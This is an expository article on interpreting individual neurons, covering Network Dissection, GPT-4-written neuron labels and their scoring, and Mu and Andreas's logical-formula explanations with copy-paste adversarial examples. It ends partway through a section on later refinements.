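# Compositional and graph-based explanations of individual neurons in transformers

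## Neurons, single labels and how an explanation is scored

A compositional or graph-based explanation of a neuron has several parts, unlike a single label such as "citations". It may join concepts with AND, OR and NOT, set out the chains of words that make the neuron respond, or place the neuron in a network of others that respond along with it. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside neural networks, turned to such explanations because single labels kept failing. Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, and many respond to one thing only in a particular context. How useful a structured explanation is depends on how well it captures those several meanings and whether it still predicts the neuron's behaviour on text that wasn't used to write it.

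### What a neuron computes

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, also called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each token's vector separately. The neurons are the hidden units of the feed-forward block. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write the activation of a plain neuron $j$ as

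$$a_j = \sigma(\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}^{j} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_{\text{in}}^{j})$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the vector that enters the block, $\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}^{j}$ holds the neuron's input weights, $b_{\text{in}}^{j}$ is a constant called the bias, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. In OpenAI's GPT-2 models, $\sigma$ is the GeLU, $\sigma(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$, where $z$ is the weighted sum plus bias and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The GeLU leaves clearly positive sums almost unchanged and brings clearly negative ones close to zero. For example, a sum of 2 gives an activation of about 1.95, and a sum of −2 gives about −0.05.

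Each neuron also has a vector of output weights. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the block's output is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation (plus a constant in models that keep bias terms). The input weights therefore determine when a neuron responds, and the output weights determine how it affects the rest of the computation. Most explanations of neurons describe only when they respond. Most current models use gated neurons, which multiply two weighted sums together; Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give Llama 3 as an example in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

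Studies differ on how high a neuron's activation must be to count as firing. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) counts any activation above zero. Other work counts only the top fraction of a percent of activations. A label that fits a neuron well at this higher threshold may fit it badly at zero.

Ferrando and colleagues justify studying single neurons, even though the model uses thousands at once, by pointing to the nonlinear function $\sigma$. In a purely linear network, one could rotate the hidden layer into arbitrary mixtures of its units, undo the rotation at the next step, and get the same output, so no individual unit would be special. Because $\sigma$ acts on every neuron separately, the same rotation would generally change the output. This makes individual neurons more likely to have a meaning of their own, but doesn't guarantee it.

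### Several meanings in one neuron

Some neurons are easy to describe. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that recur across GPT-2 models that differ only in random seed, and found that 1–5% do. One of these fires almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma, and another fires in medical text. The recurring neurons are mostly inactive, with rare strong responses, as one would expect from neurons with a single meaning. For the other neurons, the sums that enter $\sigma$ tend to follow a normal distribution.

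A polysemantic neuron fires for two or more things that people see as unrelated. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, that is labeled "days of the week". It fires on "Wednesday" but also in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, and it does not fire on "Thursday" in a sentence about grocery shopping. Barez and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which changing the neuron's activation must also change how the model behaves with respect to each concept, which a record of firings cannot establish.

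The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, often as a direction in its activations. In a toy case with two neurons and three features, feature A sets the pair of activations to (1, 0), feature B to (0, 1) and feature C to (0.71, 0.71). The first neuron fires for A and C, and the second for B and C, so both are polysemantic. When A and B occur together, they produce (1, 1), and a later layer could respond as if C were strongly present. Superposition is therefore useful only if features rarely occur together.

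Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Superposition would make neurons polysemantic, but neurons can also become polysemantic without it. They cite Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who observed polysemantic neurons in a network that had enough neurons to give every feature its own.

Sparse autoencoders came out of this line of thought. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder $E$ turns an activation vector $\mathbf{h}$ into a much longer vector $\mathbf{z}$, and its decoder $D$ rebuilds $\mathbf{h}$ from $\mathbf{z}$. In the standard version, training minimises

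$$\lVert \mathbf{h} - D(\mathbf{z}) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert_1, \qquad \mathbf{z} = E(\mathbf{h})$$

The first term penalizes a bad reconstruction. The second penalizes the total size of the entries of $\mathbf{z}$, which drives most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Each entry of $\mathbf{z}$ is a latent. Like a neuron, a latent can need a description with two parts. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a latent that fires on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". Latents often have clearer meanings than neurons, but they are units of the added network, not of the language model, so a result about latents needs a separate test before it can be applied to neurons.

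### Choosing a label from a list

The first systematic method for labelling units was made for image models. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) studied convolutional networks, in which a unit is one channel of a convolutional layer and produces a map of activations across the picture. They assembled a dataset, Broden, that labels objects, parts, materials and colours pixel by pixel in most pictures, and labels scenes and textures for the picture as a whole.

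For each unit, they found the threshold that its activations exceed at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. They enlarged the activation map to the size of the image, marked the region above the threshold, and compared it with the region that people had labelled with each concept. They measured the overlap by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area inside both regions divided by the area inside at least one of them, with each area summed over the dataset. The concept with the highest IoU became the unit's label if that IoU was above 0.04.

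That cut-off is very low. If the two regions are equally large, an IoU of 0.04 requires only about 8% of each to overlap. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises Bau and colleagues for not explaining the number, and notes that only a small fraction of units passed even in the network they rated most interpretable. In their defence, Bau and colleagues wanted to compare networks, and they report that the ranking of networks stays the same at other cut-offs. But the objection still applies to trusting any one label, because a unit can pass while most of its firings lie outside the concept.

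Human judges accepted 71% of the automatic labels on units that people had found interpretable in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels. Another experiment bears on whether single units should be labelled at all. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of the last convolutional layer with random rotated mixtures of them, which preserves the layer's information, and the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%.

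Two design choices matter for later work. The method can find only concepts that someone put into the dataset. It also keeps only the top-ranked label for each unit, although Bau and colleagues knew that one unit might detect several concepts. It therefore discards any second concept, even one that the dataset includes.

### Letting a language model write the label

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI replaced the fixed list with labels written by GPT-4, one for each of the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the pipeline, which first picks the five 64-token excerpts on which the neuron activated most strongly. It sets negative activations to zero and converts the rest to whole numbers from 0 to 10. GPT-4 receives the excerpts with these numbers and writes a short description of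 the neuron. GPT-4 then acts as a simulator and predicts an activation for every token, given only the description and new excerpts.

The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations $a$ and the predicted ones $\hat{a}$, taken over all tokens of all the scoring excerpts together:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

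The bars denote means. An $r$ of 1 means that predictions and activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. Doubling every prediction, or adding 3 to each, leaves $r$ unchanged, so the simulator has to match the pattern of the activations but not their scale.

Some labels worked well, but most did not. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces a successful example, neuron 131 in layer 5, which was labelled as responding to citations and did respond to a reference to the Testament of Moses. According to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), the average score was 0.15, and scores fell from the earlier layers to the later ones. OpenAI's announcement of the work reported that over 1,000 neurons, less than one percent of the total, had a score of at least 0.8, and that most of these were not very interesting. One likely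 cause of the poor scores, according to OpenAI, is that the method requires a short description, while a neuron may represent many distinct concepts, or one for which people have no word.

This method has been superseded, but later methods still write a label and then test it. Feldhus and Kopf list successors that label neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, and a larger group that label sparse autoencoder latents in the Pythia, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. Costs also fell. EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost 1,300 dollars with an open model, compared with roughly 200,000 dollars by earlier methods. Many pipelines also replaced simulation with yes-or-no questions. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, describes the two common forms. In detection, a language model reads a passage and judges whether any token in it fits the label. In fuzzing, it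 judges whether marked tokens in the passage fit the label.

### An explanation as a prediction

As Huang and colleagues explain, a label taken literally is a prediction that the neuron fires wherever the label applies and nowhere else. The prediction is wrong if the neuron doesn't fire where the label applies, or fires where it doesn't apply.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a neuron has the label "the word *stop*", and that someone checks it on 1,000 tokens.

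| | Neuron fires | Neuron does not fire |
|---|---|---|
| Label predicts firing | 30 | 20 |
| Label predicts no firing | 10 | 940 |

Precision is the share of predicted firings that are real, here 30 of 50, or 0.60. Recall is the share of real firings that the label predicts, here 30 of 40, or 0.75. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, $2 \times 0.60 \times 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75)$, which is 0.67. The IoU is the number of tokens with both a predicted and a real firing, 30, divided by the number with at least one of the two, 60, which gives 0.50. When computed from the same counts, IoU and F1 rank explanations in the same order, since F1 equals $2\,\text{IoU}/(1 + \text{IoU})$, but F1 is higher unless both scores are 0 or 1.

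None of the four uses the 940 tokens in the last cell, because including them can make a poor label score well. Plain accuracy, the share of all tokens that the label gets right, would be 97% for this label and 96% for one that never predicted any firing.

The two errors also need different fixes. Suppose the neuron responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", and its other ten firings are on unrelated tokens, such as city names. Adding the condition about the preceding word (an AND) removes the 20 false predictions, which raises precision to 1 and IoU to 0.75. Recall stays at 0.75, because narrowing the label cannot recover the city names. Only adding a second concept with OR can do that. A single label for a polysemantic neuron therefore loses recall, or becomes so vague that it loses precision.

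Huang and colleagues measured both errors on the labels that Bills and colleagues had produced. They drew 300 neurons from those with the highest-scoring labels, at 0.8 or above. For each label, GPT-3.5 supplied 20 words or phrases that fit it, each in a sentence, and the researchers checked whether the neuron fired on them. They also searched a large corpus for tokens that made the neuron fire and asked GPT-3.5 whether those tokens fit the label. Average precision was 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. Labels paired with neurons at random got an F1 of zero, so the real labels carry information, but they did not cover half of the firings in the test.

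Within this group, the original score did not predict F1 (the correlation was −0.1). This may be partly because the range was narrow, as every neuron in the sample had scored 0.8 or more. But Huang and colleagues also show how a wrong label can get a perfect correlation. For example, a neuron might fire only on "2000" but have the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The label's precision would be 0.50 on a test with equal numbers of both years. The original score, however, used five top-activating excerpts and five random ones. If 1% of random excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts exposes the mistake is $1 - 0.99^5$, or about 5%.

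### Old data, new data and selected data

An explanation can be scored on the data that produced it or on held-out text, which played no part in building it. Network Dissection reports the first kind of score. It tries about 1,200 concepts on the Broden images, keeps the one with the highest IoU, and uses that same IoU as the unit's score. When a method picks the best of many candidates, some of the winner's lead is due to chance and does not carry over to new images. The problem gets worse when concepts can be combined, because the number of candidates then grows much faster than the number of concepts.

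Bills and colleagues scored explanations on new excerpts, but in the version that mixes top-activating and random excerpts, half were chosen because the neuron responded strongly to them. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) criticizes the wider habit of judging explanations by a neuron's strongest responses, which are a very small portion of its activations.

Chen shows how far such selection can distort a score. On a sample of 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's release, GPT-4's simulations had an average correlation of 0.160 with the true activations. OpenAI's files list the top-activating excerpts first. A rule that predicts activity throughout the first five excerpts and none in the rest, without reading any label, scored 0.227. Chen found this rule after looking at the data, which flatters it somewhat, but the reason it works is general. The correlation splits exactly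 into two parts:

$$r = r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-s)(1-\hat{s})} + r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{s\,\hat{s}}$$

Here $r_{\text{within}}$ measures agreement on tokens within the excerpts, and $r_{\text{between}}$ measures agreement on the excerpts' averages. The weights depend on $s$ and $\hat{s}$, the shares of the variation in the true and the predicted activations that lie between excerpts. A predictor can get the full score on the $r_{\text{between}}$ term by predicting which excerpts are active, without identifying which word in them matters.

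The newer yes-or-no tests have a similar weakness. Neuronpedia, a public website of explanations for latents, stores snippets of 17 tokens for a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2 small. In 91.3% of the snippets where a latent fires, the strongest activation is on the middle token. A rule that ignores the explanation and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked scored 0.979 in balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on positive and negative cases), while the language models that had read the explanations scored 0.838. The site does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the pipeline's code. The rule's score falls to 0.880 if the marks on the negative examples are placed at random instead.

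Chen then cut passages from ordinary web text at random points, so that position would not be a clue. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, simulated 49 of the latents on these passages. The average correlation was 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 when the explanations were shuffled among latents. Good explanations can therefore pass a fair test, and shuffling them is a simple way to check that the test is fair. A small scorer that Chen trained on the stored snippets did worse on the same kind of passage, losing 63% of its score.

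## Logical formulas fitted to labelled concepts

Network Dissection labels each unit with the one concept that best overlaps with its firings. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept Network Dissection's labelled images and overlap score but replaced the single concept with a logical formula. For one unit of an image classifier, their method returned (water OR river) AND NOT blue, meaning that the unit fires on water or rivers that aren't blue. OR lets an explanation cover several meanings of a unit, while AND and NOT can restrict a meaning to a certain context.

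They studied a convolutional image classifier and a small sentence classifier on top of a recurrent network, the kind of language model that transformers replaced. Neither was a transformer, though both had hidden units that resemble a transformer's neurons in some respects. This resemblance doesn't establish whether the results carry over to transformers.

### How the search builds a formula

The method first converts each of a unit's activations to yes or no, depending on whether it exceeds a threshold. This discards the strength of the response, so a formula can describe which inputs a unit fires on but not how strongly it fires. An input is one position in one picture for the image classifier and a pair of sentences for the sentence classifier.

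The method also needs a set of concepts that people or software have already labelled in the data. Each concept either applies to an input or does not. A formula $L$ combines these concepts, and its score is the IoU between the inputs where it is true and the inputs where the unit fires.

A formula is a single concept, two formulas joined with AND or OR, or a formula with NOT in front of it. There are far too many formulas to test them all. The image study had 1,105 concepts, and if one can add a concept in three ways (OR, AND, AND NOT), there are about 12 billion ways to write a formula with three concepts, though many of these are equivalent. Mu and Andreas therefore used beam search, which extends only the most promising candidates. It scores each concept on its own and keeps the ten best. It then extends each of the ten with every concept in the inventory, keeps the ten best results,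 and repeats this until the formulas reach a maximum number of concepts. Under the same assumptions, each round tests about 33,000 formulas, and a search up to ten concepts tests about 300,000.

A beam search that keeps only ten candidates at each step may discard two concepts that each score badly alone but would describe the unit well when joined by AND. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* later measured how often this kind of search misses the best formula.

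Adding one concept at a time also limits the shape of a formula. Suppose a neuron fires on "stop" after "don't" and on "bank" near "river". Its description has the form (A AND B) OR (C AND D), which the search can't reach at any length. If the search ends by adding OR D, the formula is true whenever D is present. If it ends by adding AND D, the formula is false whenever D is absent. In (A AND B) OR (C AND D), no single concept can determine the result in either way. The search can therefore handle a neuron with several meanings, or one with a single meaning that depends on context, but it has trouble with a neuron that has two meanings, each dependent on its own context.

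In an invented example of how the score guides the search, a unit fires on 100 inputs. A hit is an input where the formula is true and the unit fires.

| Formula | Inputs covered | Hits | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 60 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 60/240 = 0.25 |
| A OR B | 260 | 90 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 90/270 = 0.33 |
| (A OR B) AND NOT C | 140 | 80 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 80/160 = 0.50 |

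Adding B brings in 60 new inputs, half of which are hits. Excluding C removes 120 inputs, only 10 of which are hits. The exclusion lowers recall but improves precision by much more, so the IoU rises.

A simple rule determines which additions help. Let a formula have $I$ hits, and let $U$ be the number of inputs where the unit fires or the formula is true. An OR step that adds $h$ hits and $f$ false alarms changes the IoU from $I/U$ to $(I+h)/(U+f)$. The new hits don't enlarge $U$, because it already included them as firings that the formula had missed. The IoU therefore rises exactly when

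$$\frac{h}{f} > \frac{I}{U}$$

For AND NOT, the inequality is reversed, since the step helps when the excluded inputs contain few hits for each false alarm.

Adding a concept with OR thus raises the IoU whenever the ratio of new hits to new false alarms exceeds the current IoU. When the current IoU is low, almost any concept can qualify. At an IoU of 0.059, the average for single concepts in the image study, one hit for every 17 false alarms is enough, so a concept could enter the formula even if the unit is inactive on about 94% of the new inputs it covers. A concept usually needs a better ratio than that because it competes with other candidates. Still, its presence in a long OR formula is weak evidence that the unit responds to it reliably.

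### Units of an image classifier

The image classifier was ResNet-18, a convolutional network trained on the Places365 dataset to recognise scenes such as corridors and swimming holes. Mu and Andreas explained the 512 units of its last convolutional layer. They used scenes, objects, parts and colours as concepts, taken from ADE20k, a set of scene pictures in the Broden collection. As in Network Dissection, a unit counted as firing at the 0.5% of positions where its activation was highest.

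The mean IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept per unit to 0.099 with up to ten, an increase of 68%, and longer formulas added little. The best single label for unit 106 was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The IoU rose to 0.12 with three concepts and 0.17 with ten. The ten-concept formula included pitches, baseball fields and courts for tennis, volleyball and badminton, and excluded football fields. The unit responds to sports grounds in general, and "bullring" was the closest single concept in the inventory.

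Even the longer formulas match only a small part of what the units do. An IoU of 0.099 corresponds to an F1 score of 0.18. Mu and Andreas suggest that the remainder comes from noise in the activations, mistakes by the units, and concepts that Broden lacks.

The search also selects the best of a few hundred thousand formulas using their scores on one set of images, and the study has no held-out images on which to score the winner again. On the same data, the best formula of length up to ten can't have a lower IoU than the best single concept, because the candidates include all the single concepts. Only the size of the increase is therefore informative, and some of it may come from chance patterns in these images. Repeating the search with the activations shuffled among the images would give an estimate of how much.

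The gain from longer formulas varied a great deal between units. Mu and Andreas print the formulas for units 0 to 39 without selecting among them. For unit 0, which responds to counters and bars, the IoU was 0.075 with one concept, 0.106 with three and only 0.107 with ten. For unit 16, it was 0.031 with one concept, 0.064 with three and 0.112 with ten. The three-concept formula for unit 16 covers indoor ice rinks, basketball courts and martial arts gyms, which would make it look like a unit for gyms. The ten-concept formula adds windmills, hangars and fire escapes, among others, and Mu and Andreas classed the unit as polysemantic.

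They also counted how often different units received the same explanation. With single concepts, 15 units were labelled "pool table", and only 42% of the labels belonged to just one unit. With three concepts, 97% of the formulas were unique, and with ten, all were. Mu and Andreas take this as a sign that the units are more specialised than single labels suggest. But two formulas count as different if they differ in even one minor concept, so units with nearly the same behaviour would rarely share a formula of ten concepts.

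Mu and Andreas inspected a random sample of 128 units and their ten-concept formulas to see whether the formulas described coherent ideas. They judged that 88 units (69%) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that the other 40 (31%) were polysemantic, with at least some unrelated concepts.

| Judgement | Units | An example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction, with related words in the formula | 50 | sink OR toilet OR bathtub |
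| Abstraction, with unrelated words in the formula | 28 | cradle OR autobus OR fire escape |
| Specialisation, of the form $L_1$ AND NOT $L_2$ | 10 | (water OR river) AND NOT blue |
| Polysemantic | 40 | bookcase OR fire station OR book |

The second row shows how much these figures depend on human judgement. Cradles, buses and fire escapes all have vertical rails, and Mu and Andreas concluded that the unit detects these. Broden has no label for vertical rails, and a formula can only contain labelled concepts, so the search described the unit through objects that have rails. Judged by its formula alone, the unit would seem polysemantic, because the objects look unrelated. Counting all 28 units of this kind as polysemantic would raise the share from 31% to 53%.

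A gap in the inventory can also hide part of what a unit responds to. If a unit responded to dogs and to something nobody had labelled, its formula would mention only dogs, and the unit would seem more selective than it is. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), one referee saw the need for annotations as a main limitation, because the method would be hard to apply to new examples with new concepts. Mu and Andreas acknowledge the problem and add that annotated datasets are expensive and may be biased in what they include.

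A formula is therefore more useful for finding a unit's possible meanings than for counting them. Formulas drew attention to second and third meanings of units that Network Dissection would have given one label, but people had to look at the pictures to decide whether those meanings were really separate.

### Units of a sentence classifier

The language study used natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The data came from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has 570,000 sentence pairs.

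This classifier uses a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sentence in both directions, to turn each of the two sentences into a vector of 512 numbers. It concatenates the two vectors, their difference and their elementwise product, and passes the resulting 2,048 numbers through two hidden layers of 1,024 units each. Mu and Andreas explained the units of the second hidden layer, directly before the output. Like a transformer neuron, each unit applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum, here the ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. But each unit has one activation per sentence pair, whereas a transformer neuron has one per token.

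A unit counted as firing when its activation was above zero. Mu and Andreas took 10,000 pairs from SNLI's validation set and reported analysing only units that fired on at least 500 of them. Their inventory of over 4,000 concepts covered whether each of the 2,000 most common words, and each part of speech, occurred in the premise or the hypothesis. Four more concepts covered whether the two sentences shared more than 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of their words.

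Nobody had to label these concepts by hand, because software can find them in any text using word lists and a part-of-speech tagger. The image version of the method does need segmentation masks (outlines of the labelled regions in a picture) and is suited mainly to convolutional networks, which is how *CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating textual explanations of neurons, describes the method. The language version avoids the need for masks, but its concepts are crude. They record that a word is present but not its position, so they cannot distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog".

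Mu and Andreas added an operator called NEIGHBORS so that a group of similar words could be added to a formula in a single step. For a given word, it takes the five words with the closest vectors in GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, and joins them with OR. Closeness is measured by cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors. For example, NEIGHBORS(couch), applied to the hypothesis, is true if the hypothesis contains any of the five words nearest to "couch". Because the group depends only on GloVe distances, the unit may not respond to every word in it.

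Many of the resulting formulas describe shortcuts, rules that often give the right answer in this dataset without comparing what the two sentences mean. The table paraphrases the five-concept formulas (four concepts for unit 39) for some units.

| Unit | Formula in words | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | "nobody" in the hypothesis, with three exclusions | 0.465 |
| 15 | a form of "eat", "sit" or "sleep" in the hypothesis, without "sits" in the premise | 0.239 |
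| 133 | a word near "couch", or "inside", "home", "indoors" or "eating", in the hypothesis | 0.202 |
| 870 | "man" in the premise but not in the hypothesis, with exceptions | 0.123 |
| 99 | more than 75% of words shared, with exceptions | 0.118 |
| 473 | a noun in the premise, without "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody" in the hypothesis | 0.586 |

Units 39, 15, 133 and 870 push the classifier towards contradiction, and unit 99 pushes it towards entailment.

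Such shortcuts work because of how people made the dataset. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, explain that crowd workers had to write three hypotheses for each premise: one definitely true, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For the false one, many used a negation or described an incompatible activity, and sleeping is incompatible with most of what people do in photographs. A simple classifier that saw only the hypotheses got 67% of SNLI right, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common answer. The two words most strongly associated with contradiction were "nobody" and "sleeping", and the search found a unit for each.

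The formula for unit 39 may rest on very few examples, though. Gururangan and colleagues found "nobody" in only about 0.1% of the contradicting hypotheses in the training set. At that rate, 10,000 pairs would contain around ten occurrences or fewer. An IoU of 0.465 means that the unit fires on at most 2.2 times as many pairs as the formula covers. If the unit fired on 500 pairs, as the selection rule requires, "nobody" would have to occur in more than 230 of them. Either the unit is an exception to the rule, or the word is far more common in the validation set.

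Unit 473 has the highest IoU in the table, yet Mu and Andreas marked its meaning as unclear. Its formula is true of a large share of all pairs, since most premises contain a noun. A formula that is true of every pair gets an IoU equal to the share of pairs on which the unit fires, so the description "always" scores 0.55 for a unit that fires on 55% of pairs. In the image study, where units fire at 0.5% of positions, "always" scores 0.005, and the mean IoU for single concepts is 0.059, about 12 times as high. The lower scores of the image units may therefore be more informative than the score of unit 473.

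In the language study, the mean IoU kept rising as formulas got longer, even beyond a length of 30. Some of this rise may reflect real behaviour that short formulas miss. But a search with more than 4,000 concepts and only 10,000 inputs can also keep finding words that separate a few firings from the rest by chance. The scores come from the same inputs that the search used, so they don't distinguish between these two explanations.

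### IoU and the accuracy of the model

Mu and Andreas then asked whether the model was more accurate when units with good formulas fired. For each unit, they measured the model's accuracy on the inputs that made the unit fire, and they correlated this accuracy with the unit's IoU. In the image classifier, accuracy tended to be higher for units with higher IoU (a correlation of 0.31, with formulas of up to ten concepts). In the sentence classifier, it tended to be lower (a correlation of −0.60, with formulas of up to three).

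They attribute the difference to the two concept inventories. The image concepts are things that people considered relevant to scenes, such as beds and rivers, so a unit that tracks them closely is likely to help in recognising a scene. The language concepts are single words, parts of speech and word overlap, which are too simple for real inference, so a unit that a formula of these concepts describes well is probably relying on a shortcut. The effect of formula length fits this account. In the image classifier, the correlation grew as formulas became longer and described the units better. In the sentence classifier, the negative correlation was clearest with short formulas, which can express only the simplest rules. Whether a high IoU is a good sign therefore depends on the inventory.

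However, the account for language has a difficulty, because Mu and Andreas measured accuracy on SNLI itself, where the shortcuts usually lead to the right answer. Gururangan and colleagues split SNLI's test pairs into easy ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. Three stronger models were right on 92–93% of the easy pairs and 69–73% of the hard ones. Units that follow shortcuts should fire mostly on easy pairs, where the model should be more accurate rather than less.

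Firing rates might explain part of the negative correlation. A unit that fires on most pairs can get a high IoU from a formula that is almost always true, and the model's accuracy on those pairs will be close to its overall average. A unit that fires on only a few distinctive pairs can't get a high IoU this way, but the model may be very accurate on those pairs. A mix of such units would produce a negative correlation even if none of them followed a shortcut. Comparing only units with similar firing rates would test this explanation.

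Neither correlation measures what a unit contributes, since other units may be the reason the model is right on the inputs where that unit fires. A correlation of 0.31 accounts for only about 10% of the variation in accuracy between image units. A referee wondered whether a weak relation would mean that single units matter little or that the formulas were poor, and the correlation doesn't show which.

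### Inputs built from a formula

If a formula describes a unit correctly, a person should be able to use it to write an input that changes what the model does. Mu and Andreas tried this with what they call "copy-paste" adversarial examples (adversarial examples are inputs designed to make a model fail). A person reads the formula and makes an obvious edit, such as pasting an object into a picture or adding a word to a sentence. Adversarial examples for images usually involve changes that are too small to see, which a program computes by optimisation.

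The approach relies on the units being directly before the output. Each unit has a weight for every class, and its activation times that weight is its contribution to that class's score. Unit 39, the "nobody" unit, has a weight of 0.047 for contradiction and −0.117 for entailment. At an illustrative activation of 10, it would raise the contradiction score relative to the entailment score by $10 \times (0.047 + 0.117) = 1.64$. Because the classifier turns scores into probabilities with an exponential function, this would multiply the odds of contradiction over entailment by $e^{1.64}$, or about 5. Most neurons in a transformer are many layers away from the output, so one can't read their effect from a single weight.

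For images, Mu and Andreas looked for units with a large weight for a scene but a formula that didn't quite fit it. The unit for water that isn't blue contributes to "swimming hole". When they coloured the water blue in a picture of a swimming hole, the prediction changed to "grotto". Another unit, which contributes to "clean room", also responds to ice and igloos, and pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the prediction to "clean room". This polysemantic unit made the model fail in a way that its formula had suggested, so its second meaning was more than an artefact of the search.

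They showed the same pictures to three other networks trained on Places365: AlexNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161. The change in water colour misled many of the networks, which suggests that the cause is in the training pictures. The igloo did not work across the networks, so this failure seems to be particular to the ResNet-18 they had examined. The size and position of the pasted object also mattered. If it was too small, the prediction usually did not change. The igloo worked quite reliably in ResNet-18 across sizes and positions, but a cradle pasted into a street to produce "fire escape" worked less consistently.

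In one sentence example, the premise described three women preparing a meal in a kitchen, and the hypothesis was "The ladies are cooking." The classifier correctly predicted entailment. Mu and Andreas then changed the hypothesis to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking." The correct answer became neutral, since the premise doesn't rule out other cooks, but the classifier predicted contradiction, as expected from the formula for unit 39. Adding "near a couch" to a sentence about women around a table had the same effect through unit 133.

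In two other examples, Mu and Andreas edited the premise so that the correct answer changed while the trigger words in the hypothesis stayed the same. In one, the premise described a woman reaching into a golf hole and the hypothesis described a woman sitting down, which is a contradiction. When they deleted the part about reaching into the hole, the correct answer became neutral, but the classifier still predicted contradiction. Unit 15 responds to "sitting" in the hypothesis, which the edit left unchanged.

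These inputs are the study's only test on data that the search had not used. They show that a formula can help a person anticipate a mistake, including one caused by a unit's unexpected second meaning. However, the researchers selected the examples, and there are only a handful. Another referee found them "tantalizing" but objected that there were "no large-scale measurements, tables, or graphs". It is therefore unclear how many edits a person would have to try before one worked, or whether edits that ignored the formulas would work as often.

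A formula predicts only whether one unit fires, but the reported outcome of the edits is the whole model's prediction, which depends on all the units in the layer. Adding "nobody" to a sentence may activate several units that favour contradiction, so the prediction might have changed without unit 39. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, describes the method as a simplification that relates the words in an input only to the activation of a single neuron. Connecting that neuron to the model's answer would require setting its activation to zero on the edited input and checking whether the mistake went away. Mu and Andreas warn against treating a formula as causal proof that a model encodes a concept. They add that a missing formula doesn't prove that the concept is absent, because a model can spread a concept over several neurons.

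A stricter test would replace the units with their formulas and run the rest of the model on the result. The rest of the model would then receive every error the formulas make about when the units fire, on new inputs as well as old ones. Mu and Andreas list this test among their open questions.

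## Checks on the formulas' coverage, search and accuracy on new inputs

Mu and Andreas fitted their image formulas to only the strongest 0.5% of each unit's activations. They chose each formula with a search that can miss better ones, and they scored it on the same images they had used in the search. Later studies examined each of these choices, but only in image models.

### Formulas for weaker activations

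The next layer of a network also receives a unit's weaker activations, so a formula for the strongest 0.5% may leave out much of what the unit contributes. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) extended the search to the whole range. The method uses k-means, which puts each value in the group with the nearest average, to split a unit's non-zero activations into five intervals, from the weakest (cluster 1) to the strongest (cluster 5). It then looks for a separate three-concept formula for each interval, and counts the unit as firing wherever its activation lies inside that interval. When the researchers tried more than five clusters, the extra ones mostly repeated the same formulas.

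Five searches per unit would have been slow, since the original search took about an hour. The method therefore estimates the highest IoU each candidate formula could have, using the sizes and positions of the concept regions, and skips candidates whose estimate is too low. This cut the number of exact IoU computations per search from about 40,000 to 129 on average, and the time to under two minutes, without changing the selected formula.

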